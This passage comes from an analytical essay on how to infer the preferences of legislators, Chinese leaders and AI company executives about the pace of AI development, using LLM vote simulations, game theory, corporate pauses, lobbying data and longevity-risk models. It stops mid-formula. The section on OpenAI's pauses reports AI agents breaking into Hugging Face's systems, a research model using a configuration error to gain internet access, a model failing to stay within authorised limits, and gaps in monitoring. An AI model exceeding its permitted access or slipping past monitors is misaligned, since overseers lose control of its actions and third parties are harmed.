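A legislator's party is enough to predict most of her votes, so a language model is useful only if it does better. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, asked models to play each of 710 members in 47 important votes from 2024. The prompt gave the member's name, age, sex, birthplace, country, national party and European group, along with anonymised speeches from the debate.

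The best model scored 0.793 on a measure that averages performance across votes for, votes against and abstentions, weighted by how common each is. Predicting a vote in favour every time scored 0.666, but this is a weak baseline because it ignores party. A smaller model scored 0.681 when given only the member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with the full description, so adding the party accounted for almost all the improvement.

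*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) allows a fairer comparison. It also tests models on European Parliament votes, but it leaves out abstentions and uses equal numbers of votes for and against, so that guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | What it uses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Nothing | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o without the speech | Topic and member's sex | 50.4% |
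| Group's most common vote | Member's group and its past votes | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o with the speech | Topic and member's own speech | 84.2% |
| Group's majority on the same proposal | How the member's colleagues voted | 88.3% |

GPT-4o easily beat a baseline that predicted each member would cast her group's most common past vote. But about 88% of the past votes were in favour, so the baseline mostly predicted yes. Someone who knew each group's line on the proposal would have done better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o also relied on a speech in which the member had often made her position clear. Given neither the speech nor the member's group, it did no better than chance.

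Newer models may interpret speeches better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. They still can't use speeches that haven't been given yet, so these results are weak evidence that a model could forecast a vote on AI months ahead.

Overall accuracy can also hide whether a model finds the legislators an analyst is most interested in. Suppose 45 of a party's 50 members vote against an AI bill and 5 defy their leaders to support it. Predicting that everyone follows the party is right for 90% of members but finds none of the rebels. A model that identifies 3 of the 5 rebels but also wrongly names 4 loyal members is right for only 88%, yet it is more useful to someone looking for legislators who may privately favour restraint.

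### Memory, stereotypes and prompts

If a model's training data include the result of a vote, the model can repeat that result instead of predicting it. Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama 3, one of their two main models, because its developers said its training data ended before the first vote in the study, but the researchers couldn't verify this. The developers of the other model, Qwen2.5, haven't disclosed when its training data ended. A cleaner test uses only votes held after a model's release. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) did this for referendums and found no significant difference between earlier and later votes in how well the models' answers matched the positions they were compared with. Some models had as few as eight later votes, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

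Models also rely on stereotypes of parties. In the simulation by Kreutner and colleagues, members of the same group voted slightly more alike than they did in reality. The best model almost never predicted abstentions, and the models that predicted more of them usually got them wrong. When the researchers replaced the debate speeches with invented speeches arguing the opposite side, simulated members of the far left and far right changed their votes much more than centrists did. The simulated positions seem to have come partly from the prompt rather than from stable knowledge of the politicians.

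Results for particular parties don't carry over well from one study to another. The Greens were among the groups that Kreutner and colleagues predicted best, but when Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it predicted only 66% of Green votes correctly, compared with 88% for the liberal Renew group. The balanced test set may explain some of this, since a model that expects Greens to vote yes will do badly when half the votes are no. On AI, social democrats may be especially hard to simulate because their speeches divide between worry about workers and enthusiasm for investment, and a stereotype of the average social democrat would misrepresent both groups.

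Small changes to a prompt can also alter a model's answers. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had models imitate 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policies. Swapping the order of the two options changed between 12% and 31% of the models' choices. In the main comparisons, the simulated people varied at most about a tenth as much as the real ones.

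On one set of Chilean policy choices, the models matched the real person's choice 53% to 61% of the time. Picking whichever policy was more popular with other Chileans was right 68% of the time. That method had the advantage of learning from real answers, but its better result shows how little information the models had about individuals. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia studied ordinary citizens. Models have more information about famous politicians, but their predictions could be just as poor for an obscure legislator.

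Anyone using a language model to forecast a legislator's vote on AI should ask the question in several wordings and in both orders, because a forecast that changes with the wording reflects the prompt more than the legislator. They should also record the answers before the vote.

### Reading China's leaders

These methods are of little use where legislators don't openly disagree. China's National People's Congress, for example, amended the constitution in 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2. China is also not among the 33 countries whose debates Chueri and Törnberg collected. Outsiders who want to know what China's leaders think about AI mostly read Communist Party resolutions, government plans and speeches by Xi Jinping.

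These texts combine ambition with concern. In a 2017 plan, the government aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. Four months later the government published its "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through most of the economy. The simplest interpretation is that the leadership wants both to regulate AI and to develop it quickly. These documents show little sign that it wants a slower pace.

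Translation makes the concern harder to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A call for AI *anquan* might express fear of losing control of advanced systems or fear that chatbots will spread dissent. Interpretation also depends on the audience, since party resolutions are instructions to officials, while a speech at an international conference may be meant to reassure foreigners. When hundreds of officials repeat a phrase of Xi's, analysts should count the repetitions as one piece of evidence, because the officials' careers depend on repeating it.

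An analyst can test an interpretation by writing down what it predicts before checking the evidence. If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, they should eventually require tests for dangerous capabilities and punish developers who skip them. If they mainly fear dissent, new rules and inspections should concentrate on what chatbots tell users. Budgets, appointments and enforcement are better evidence than speeches because they take money and political effort. Two readers should code the documents separately, without knowing which interpretation the analyst prefers.

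The method needs a test on past cases. China banned cryptocurrency trading and mining in 2021, and an analyst could check whether earlier official texts pointed to the ban. The test should also include technologies that leaders described in similarly worried terms but never restricted, because otherwise it would leave out false alarms.

Asking a language model for the leadership's views would not avoid these problems. Nobody could have surveyed the Politburo, so this case does not meet Wu's condition for replacing experts with a model. The model would mostly repeat official texts and foreign commentary on them, including the commentators' mistakes.

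Even an accurate forecast of Chinese policy would leave the leaders' private preferences uncertain, because they may want a slower pace but expect the United States to race ahead. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 could provide better evidence. If China offered limits that bound both countries and accepted inspections at home, it would be hard to argue that its leaders simply wanted to go faster. If China refused, its leaders might want speed or might just distrust the United States.

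## What AI companies' conduct shows about their leaders' preferences

Company leaders make most of their decisions in private, but outsiders can see which models a company delays, what it spends, and which laws and candidates it supports. This conduct is hard to interpret. A company may race because its leader wants to or because she fears a rival will overtake it. Economists call this an identification problem.

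### Three games that end in a race

Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race. The table shows how much one company's leader values each outcome under three sets of preferences.

| Game | Both pause | Both race | Race alone | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Preference for racing | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader does better by racing, whether her rival races or pauses. Racing gives her 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. She would still rather have both companies pause than both race.

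In the assurance game, a leader wants to pause if her rival does, because pausing together is worth 3 to her and racing alone is worth only 2. If she thinks her rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so she pauses only if q is above one half. Grace's game about dangerous AI is an assurance game when the chance of destruction is between 0.45 and 0.9, and a prisoner's dilemma when it is lower. A leader who becomes more worried about AI can therefore move from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game.

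A leader who prefers racing also races whatever her rival does, but she would rather race than have both sides pause. She might think AI will soon cure diseases, or expect to win.

Racing is consistent with all three games, so an observer needs other evidence to tell them apart. One test is to offer the leader an enforceable mutual pause. She would accept it in the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game, where a shared pause is worth 3 and a race 1, so a refusal points to a preference for racing. Another test is whether she stops once her rivals have verifiably stopped, as she would in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

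These tests are harder to apply to real companies. A leader may refuse a pause because she doubts that anyone can enforce it, or because it leaves out Chinese companies. A leader who prefers racing also loses much less by publicly supporting a mutual pause than by accepting one. She loses 2 points if the pause happens, but if she thinks her support makes it 5 percentage points more likely, her expected loss from supporting it is only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points, which a little good publicity could offset.

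In every game, a company that pauses while its rival races gets a payoff of 0, so none of the games predicts that a company will pause alone. A company that does must have some other reason. Its leader may be convinced that the next model is unsafe, fear lawsuits, hope to influence regulation or want publicity. The pause may also be too short for rivals to exploit. It helps to ask what each company gave up by pausing and which of these reasons would have led us to expect the pause.

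### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause alone if necessary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy required the company to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

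The new policy still contains two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors' progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. "Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

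These promises would suit a leader in the assurance game, but one in the prisoner's dilemma would want to break them because she gains most by racing alone. However, making the promises has so far required little sacrifice, and Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is strong enough. The promise about a lead may seldom apply, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

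A desire for good publicity is a poor explanation for Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the revision damaged the company's reputation. Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Fear of regulation is also a poor explanation, because Anthropic (2026) described the political climate as anti-regulatory. The company also argued that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

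The revision is consistent with a leader who fears being overtaken. It is also consistent with one who always meant to race and withdrew the promise before keeping it required a sacrifice, since Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Under the policy, the chief executive and a safety officer propose changes and the board approves them, so the revision is stronger evidence of what Anthropic's leadership would jointly accept than of what Amodei alone prefers.

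### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. It reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July, that it had suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. The same month, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that can act without step-by-step instructions) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published by OpenAI on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model.

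OpenAI then began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system that adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The company restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had critical hacking capabilities but judged its safeguards good enough for release.

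In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

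The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, which matters if rivals are only a few months apart. Shelving a model also gives up revenue. A leader who cared only about speed would accept these losses only if they expected to lose more by continuing.

After the Hugging Face break-in, the risk of liability probably gave OpenAI a reason to act. If OpenAI had changed nothing and its agents had broken into another company, it would have had a weak defence in court. Concern about liability therefore predicts the training pauses well, as well as the decision to shelve a model that had failed internal tests. Regulation is another plausible motive, although Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI volunteered its plan to delay Astra. Publicity explains why a company would announce a pause better than it explains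 why the company would accept the delay.

We would also expect the pauses if OpenAI's leaders were convinced of the need for caution, but then we would expect better monitoring before the break-in too. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring system had not covered all training runs in which models used tools. Its leaders may have become more worried as they learned more, but they resumed training once they had new controls. The pauses therefore show a willingness to stop and fix particular faults, which is a weaker preference than wanting AI to develop more slowly.

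The pauses also gave rivals little reason to pause. OpenAI announced its August pause when it was apparently already over, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the 1 October restart on 23 October. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the repairs. A leader in the assurance game pauses only if she thinks her rival probably will too, and she can't learn that from announcements made weeks late.

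### Agreeing to slow down

In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed the idea within nine hours. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed almost at once and Elon Musk of xAI also expressed support. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

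Leaders in the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game would welcome a joint slowdown. But a leader who prefers racing might also say she welcomed it, because disagreeing would make her look reckless. Zuckerberg's answer is more informative because it went against the prevailing mood. He may prefer racing, or he may think companies can delay unsafe models without an agreement. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagreed with slowing down, but his company sells the chips that AI developers use, so its commercial interest is enough to explain his answer.

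Companies had even less to lose when they endorsed the employee letter in July. A company whose researchers could easily find other jobs has good reason to support their letter whatever its leader thinks of it.

A promise to admit outside evaluators is more useful. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed in September to having evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. If evaluators could confirm to rivals that a training run had stopped, they would provide the verification that the assurance game requires. However, there is no penalty for breaking either promise, or for breaking the voluntary accord that company leaders signed at the White House later that month.

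### Anthropic's delay and the November proposals

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said it would make up for some of the delay.

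He called six weeks very substantial, and if the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half of Anthropic's lead. The direct computing cost of the delay is harder to estimate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $1.70 for every dollar spent on computing. Anthropic therefore spent about $9.9 billion on computing in the quarter, or $4.6 billion every six weeks. The computing cost of the delay must have been much lower than that, because the company could still use its chips to serve customers and do other research.

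Liability explains this delay less well than it explains OpenAI's pauses, because Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Leaders acting from conviction would be expected to delay a model, as would leaders who wanted to influence regulation. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety laws more likely. A company that has just delayed its own model is better placed to advise on those laws. Anthropic may also have wanted publicity, since it had listed its shares on the stock exchange only 11 days earlier.

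Amodei also asked Congress for something close to an enforceable mutual pause. He wanted the government to be able to halt the development of dangerous models, and he wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and raising the limits as safety methods improved. But they did not specify the government's role or how it would punish violations, so it is unclear whether they wanted binding restraint.

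A leader's support for a law is stronger evidence of their preferences when the law is more likely to pass, because a leader who secretly prefers racing then has more to lose. The details of draft laws can also reveal more about those preferences than essays do. In October a bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of its main lobbyists then promised to revise the part about whether federal rules would override state laws. In November Amodei argued that states should be free to set stricter rules. He may have held this view all along, or the reaction to the draft may have changed the company's position.

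Competition law is a further obstacle, because regulators might treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel. A leader who wants to race could use this as an excuse, but one who wants a mutual pause would try to change the law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and it has lobbied for antitrust protection for companies that share information. This is modest evidence that it wants cooperation, though companies can share security information without slowing down.

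OpenAI has also sought some binding rules. In its newsletter *Pacing our model development*, the company called for California to require developers to monitor their most advanced models during training. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, so the law would mainly raise costs for competitors that don't. A leader worried about AI would want the law, but so would one who only wanted to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

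### Spending on computing power

The same newsletter announced that OpenAI had joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic has infrastructure commitments of at least $518 billion, more than two and a half times its revenue target for 2028.

AI companies' heavy spending is consistent with all three games, so it doesn't rule out that their leaders want to slow down. A leader who would accept a mutual pause still needs chips in case nobody else agrees to one, and she can also use them to run existing products and test models for safety. The spending is better evidence of what she expects from customers and rivals than of what she would prefer.

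Large bills may still change a leader's preferences later, because the company needs its revenue to keep growing and any pause becomes more damaging. Suppose this reduces the value of a shared pause in the assurance game from 3 to 1.5. Racing alone, worth 2, would then be better for the leader than pausing together, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. If the value of a shared pause fell below 1, the leader would prefer a race to a shared pause. A leader could therefore sincerely support a pause in 2026 and oppose the same pause two years later.

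### Lobbying and election money

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. They reported spending $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million respectively, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Adding the first-half figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* brings the total for the first nine months to about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI. Meta spent $5.9 million in a single quarter, more than either company's nine-month total, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

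These totals are weak evidence of preferences, because companies lobby on opposite sides. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, for example, but Amodei supports tighter controls on chips, which would restrict Nvidia's sales. The sums are also small for companies of this size. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 it earned.

Election spending is easier to interpret because the two main groups disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Both are networks of super PACs, American campaign committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours light federal regulation, and its donors include Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First favours stricter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*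 reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterm elections and Public First more than $63 million.

Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a related nonprofit. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the use of its money for elections. The gift could still have helped campaigns indirectly if it paid for other work and left more of the network's money for them.

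The largest fight was over Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI law, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him. Sledge found that, by late October, the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, where money can win a legislator's goodwill but is unlikely to change who gets elected. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

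Brockman's donations show how staff can influence a leader's conduct. He gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2026 and planned to give another $25 million, but withdrew the second gift after OpenAI employees objected strongly following the Bores race. The first gift is fairly good evidence that he wanted light regulation at the time, because it cost him money and angered some of his staff. The withdrawal is weaker evidence that he changed his mind, since he had an obvious reason to avoid further conflict with employees. In November he co-signed the essay calling for limits on superintelligence. He may want few rules for today's AI and strict ones for superintelligence, or he may have become more worried during the year.

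Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Public First's spending contradicts this, though personal donations fit his claim better. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, while Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. But people who give to a party usually care about many issues, so these gifts are weaker evidence of their views on AI than a donation to Leading the Future.

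### Are the warnings marketing?

People who suspect that AI companies' warnings are marketing can suspect their conduct too. The strongest version of the argument is that nearly every cautious step the companies' leaders have taken could also make them money. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti has argued that a slower pace makes it easier to show investors a profit, because each new model costs far more than the last. Regulation can burden smaller competitors, and export controls hold back Chinese ones. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition.

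Anthropic's record gives this argument some support. The company withdrew its promise to pause before keeping it had become expensive. Amodei wants new rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he has not said where the threshold should be, so smaller developers do not yet know whether they would be exempt. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day he announced the delay.

The share price is the weakest part of the case. UA.News reports that the shares had already been recovering from a fall. On the same day, a brokerage firm began recommending them and MSCI added the company to one of its stock indexes. The delay may have had no effect on the price, or even reduced it.

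The economist Alex Tabarrok has replied to the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that capture normally happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas politicians are debating AI in public, before voters who distrust the industry. Companies lose power over an issue as it becomes more important politically, which makes capture harder. It is still possible, though, because few voters will read the technical definitions that determine which companies a law covers.

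Some of what companies have done is also poor marketing. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity involving its agents. These disclosures are unlikely to reassure customers, though OpenAI may have made them for fear of liability. If Anthropic only wanted to look careful, it had good reason to keep its promise to pause, at least until keeping it became expensive.

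Leaders can also be sincere about a danger and profit from warning about it. Observers can tell the two motives apart only when caution becomes unprofitable. Amodei has said he will extend Anthropic's delay if he is not satisfied with its safety work by January. According to UA.News, a longer delay is the main risk for investors and could affect the company's results in the second half of 2027. If he extends it while rivals continue training and the shares fall, marketing will be a much less plausible explanation for his caution. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January as planned, outsiders will learn little about his motives, because a sincere leader satisfied with the new safeguards would do the same.

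## Predicting preferences from age, wealth and power

A leader's conduct often leaves their motives unclear, so another method infers preferences from interests. An analyst works out what someone would gain and lose if AI developed faster, then assumes the person wants whatever benefits them most. Analysts can use this method on leaders who never answer surveys, because it requires only facts such as age, shareholdings and job. It fails if the analyst misjudges someone's interests, or if people don't follow their interests.

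### Trading risk for a longer life

Some people who expect superintelligence also expect it to end ageing. For them, delay raises the risk of dying before the treatment exists.

Take a woman who cares only about her own life. Let h be her chance of dying in the next year, and p the chance that AI arrives safely and ends ageing. If AI arrives on schedule, she has to survive the year first, so her chance of a very long life is (1 − h)p. Now suppose that developers could finish a year sooner, but that hurrying adds a risk r of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Her chance becomes p − r. She prefers the faster schedule if

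p − r > (1 − h)p, which simplifies to r < h × p.

An American aged 70 has roughly a 2% chance of dying within a year. If p is 50%, she would accept up to 1% of added risk for a one-year speed-up. At 40, her chance of dying would be about 0.2%, so she would accept only up to 0.1%. Two equally selfish people with the same beliefs about AI can therefore differ tenfold in the risk they would accept.

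The calculation assumes that she values a very long life so much that one ordinary year counts for nothing by comparison. It also assumes that she would get the treatment and that it would save her from whatever would have killed her that year. Rich people tend to live longer, so a wealthy 70-year-old has a lower h and should be somewhat more cautious than this.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a technique that makes AI somewhat safer might persuade a selfish developer to go ahead instead of waiting.

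Concern for other people changes the ceiling. It becomes p times the average of everyone's yearly chance of death, weighted by how much she cares about each person. Suppose the 70-year-old cares about two children aged 40 and four young grandchildren as much as she cares about herself. With a yearly chance of death of 0.02% for each grandchild, the average is

(2% + 2 × 0.2% + 4 × 0.02%) / 7 ≈ 0.35%,

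and her ceiling falls from 1% to about 0.18%. But a 40-year-old who cares equally about herself and her two 70-year-old parents has an average of 1.4%, which raises her ceiling from 0.1% to 0.7%. Family ties therefore bring the old and the young closer together. Concern for people not yet born lowers the ceiling for everyone, because a catastrophe would prevent their lives and a speed-up would not save them from dying this year.

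### How much risk would people endorse?

In a 2025 online debate, participants estimated how much extra existential risk most people would accept to get advanced AI a year earlier. One thought the common-sense answer was closer to 0.1% than to 1%, because people care more about their children and humanity's future than about defeating ageing. Another thought society would endorse about 0.01%, and said they would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted 0.1%. A third thought the common-sense answer was closer to 1%.

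About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. By the formula above, someone who cared equally about everyone alive and about nobody else would accept at most 0.7%, even if AI were certain to end ageing. Someone who answers 1% is therefore giving extra weight to older people or counting other benefits of AI.

The participant who favoured 1% argued that revealed preferences suggest people care mostly about those already alive. Societies spend vastly more on healthcare than on preventing human extinction, governments run up debts that later generations must repay, and birth rates are falling. The participant who favoured 0.1% replied that societies also spend very little on research into ageing, and that people neglect simple ways to prolong their own lives. The counterargument, which this participant partly accepted, was that much ordinary medicine already benefits older people and that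 most people would eagerly buy an anti-ageing treatment that worked.

Such spending is weak evidence about AI, because people who pay for a hip operation aren't choosing between a longer life and human extinction. People may also have fewer children because of housing costs. Governments accept nuclear risks that they could reduce, but this may reflect inertia more than a considered preference. One participant pointed out that people may refuse to add a 0.1% risk to gain a year, yet also be unwilling to give up a year to remove the same risk.

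The participants also disagreed about what a delay would achieve. The one who favoured 1% doubted that even a long delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, while the one who favoured 0.1% thought a well-timed five-year pause could halve it. If the risk starts at 20%, halving it over five years removes two percentage points per year of delay, which is enough to justify the pause on any of the participants' figures, including 1%. An executive who opposes a pause may therefore value safety as much as its supporters do, but expect the pause to achieve little.

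### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applied similar reasoning to everyone now alive. Bostrom had spent much of his career warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity's long-term future, but here he took a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

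His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

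The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years. Both delays are longer if people value future years less, and shorter if they expect life after superintelligence to be much better.

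These results use an average death rate, but the model can also apply to one person. The table below assumes that risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and that a person's death rate rises by 8% with each year of age. The middle column uses the earlier formula, with p at 50%.

| Age | Yearly chance of death | Ceiling for a one-year speed-up | Best delay for that person |
|---|---|---|---|
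| 40 | 0.2% | 0.1% | About 14 years |
| 70 | 2% | 1% | About 18 months |
| 80 | 5% | 2.5% | None |

A selfish 40-year-old should want a much longer delay than most governments have discussed. Bostrom noted that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait, and the launch may never happen. He thought competition would probably prevent this unless one company, country or international body controlled the decision.

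When Bostrom assumed that safety research would speed up once developers had a complete system to study, the best plan was often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He summarised this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who agrees with him might oppose a pause today but support one later, so their opposition would be a poor guide to what they would do at the most dangerous stage.

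Critics mostly objected to what Bostrom left out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that people's preferences differ greatly from a wish to maximise their own well-being. He thinks the average person would reject with disbelief an offer of a 1,000-year life at a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He also cares about future generations and would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them, and that counting years of healthy life misses this.

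Bostrom replied that he was examining one perspective without claiming it was correct. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but pointed out that concern for parents favours an earlier one. Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. The critic also thought governments clearly care about the future, since they plan decades ahead for climate change and nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on these problems than on people alive now.

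Another objection was that the basic model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would find a proposal that kills 97% of people monstrous, and a 97% chance of killing everyone could also end humanity. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable.

A forecast depends more on whether decision-makers share Bostrom's perspective than on whether it is right. His paper gives several reasons they may not act on the interests he calculates. They may have different beliefs about the risk, care about grandchildren or future generations, want glory, profit or influence, misunderstand their own interests, or hide views that others would condemn.

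### Do older people want faster AI?

If the hope of living longer strongly influenced opinion, older people would be keener on fast AI development. The polls don't show this consistently, since the December and January Fox polls found opposite age patterns.

Age predicts politicians' positions poorly too. If they cared only about living longer, President Trump, who is 80, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who is 85, would both want AI as soon as possible. Trump opposes slowing AI, but Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic are in their early forties and by the same reasoning should be willing to wait for years, yet they run two of the fastest-moving AI companies.

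Some leaders think about living longer. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, talking about organ transplants and possibly living to 150. Altman has invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to add ten years to healthy human life. But Xi and Putin were discussing biotechnology, and someone can pay for longevity research without wanting to risk a catastrophe for a longer life.

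People might also hide this motive. In a 2023 forum post, one person wrote that they wanted AI to arrive at the last moment that would still save them and their close relatives, and that they suspected others secretly felt the same. When they had said this in person, listeners seemed suspicious or hostile. One reply to the post said that most decent people would give up their own lives to prevent human extinction. Given such reactions, a politician who wanted faster AI to avoid dying would probably talk about cancer patients or China instead. The absence of public statements is therefore weak evidence against the motive, but it is no reason to assume the motive is common.

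### What the wealthy gain and lose

Some people have a more immediate, financial reason to want faster AI. Founders, early investors and long-serving employees of AI companies may hold most of their wealth in company shares, so a rule that delays the next model could cost them a large sum within months. Altman is a partial exception. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. If that remained true, his reasons for building quickly would have more to do with ambition, influence or his beliefs about AI than with the company's share price.

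Most legislators have less at stake. Suppose a member of Congress has $600,000 in a fund that tracks the American stock market, and a third of it is in companies that depend on AI. A law that cut those companies' value by 10% would cost her $20,000. Losing her seat would cost her far more, since her salary is $174,000 a year. Her financial interest in AI shares is probably weaker than her interest in pleasing voters, donors and party leaders.

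Rich people also have less to gain from a gamble with their lives. In Bostrom's framework, someone whose life AI would improve but not lengthen should accept a risk of death up to

1 − q₀/q₁,

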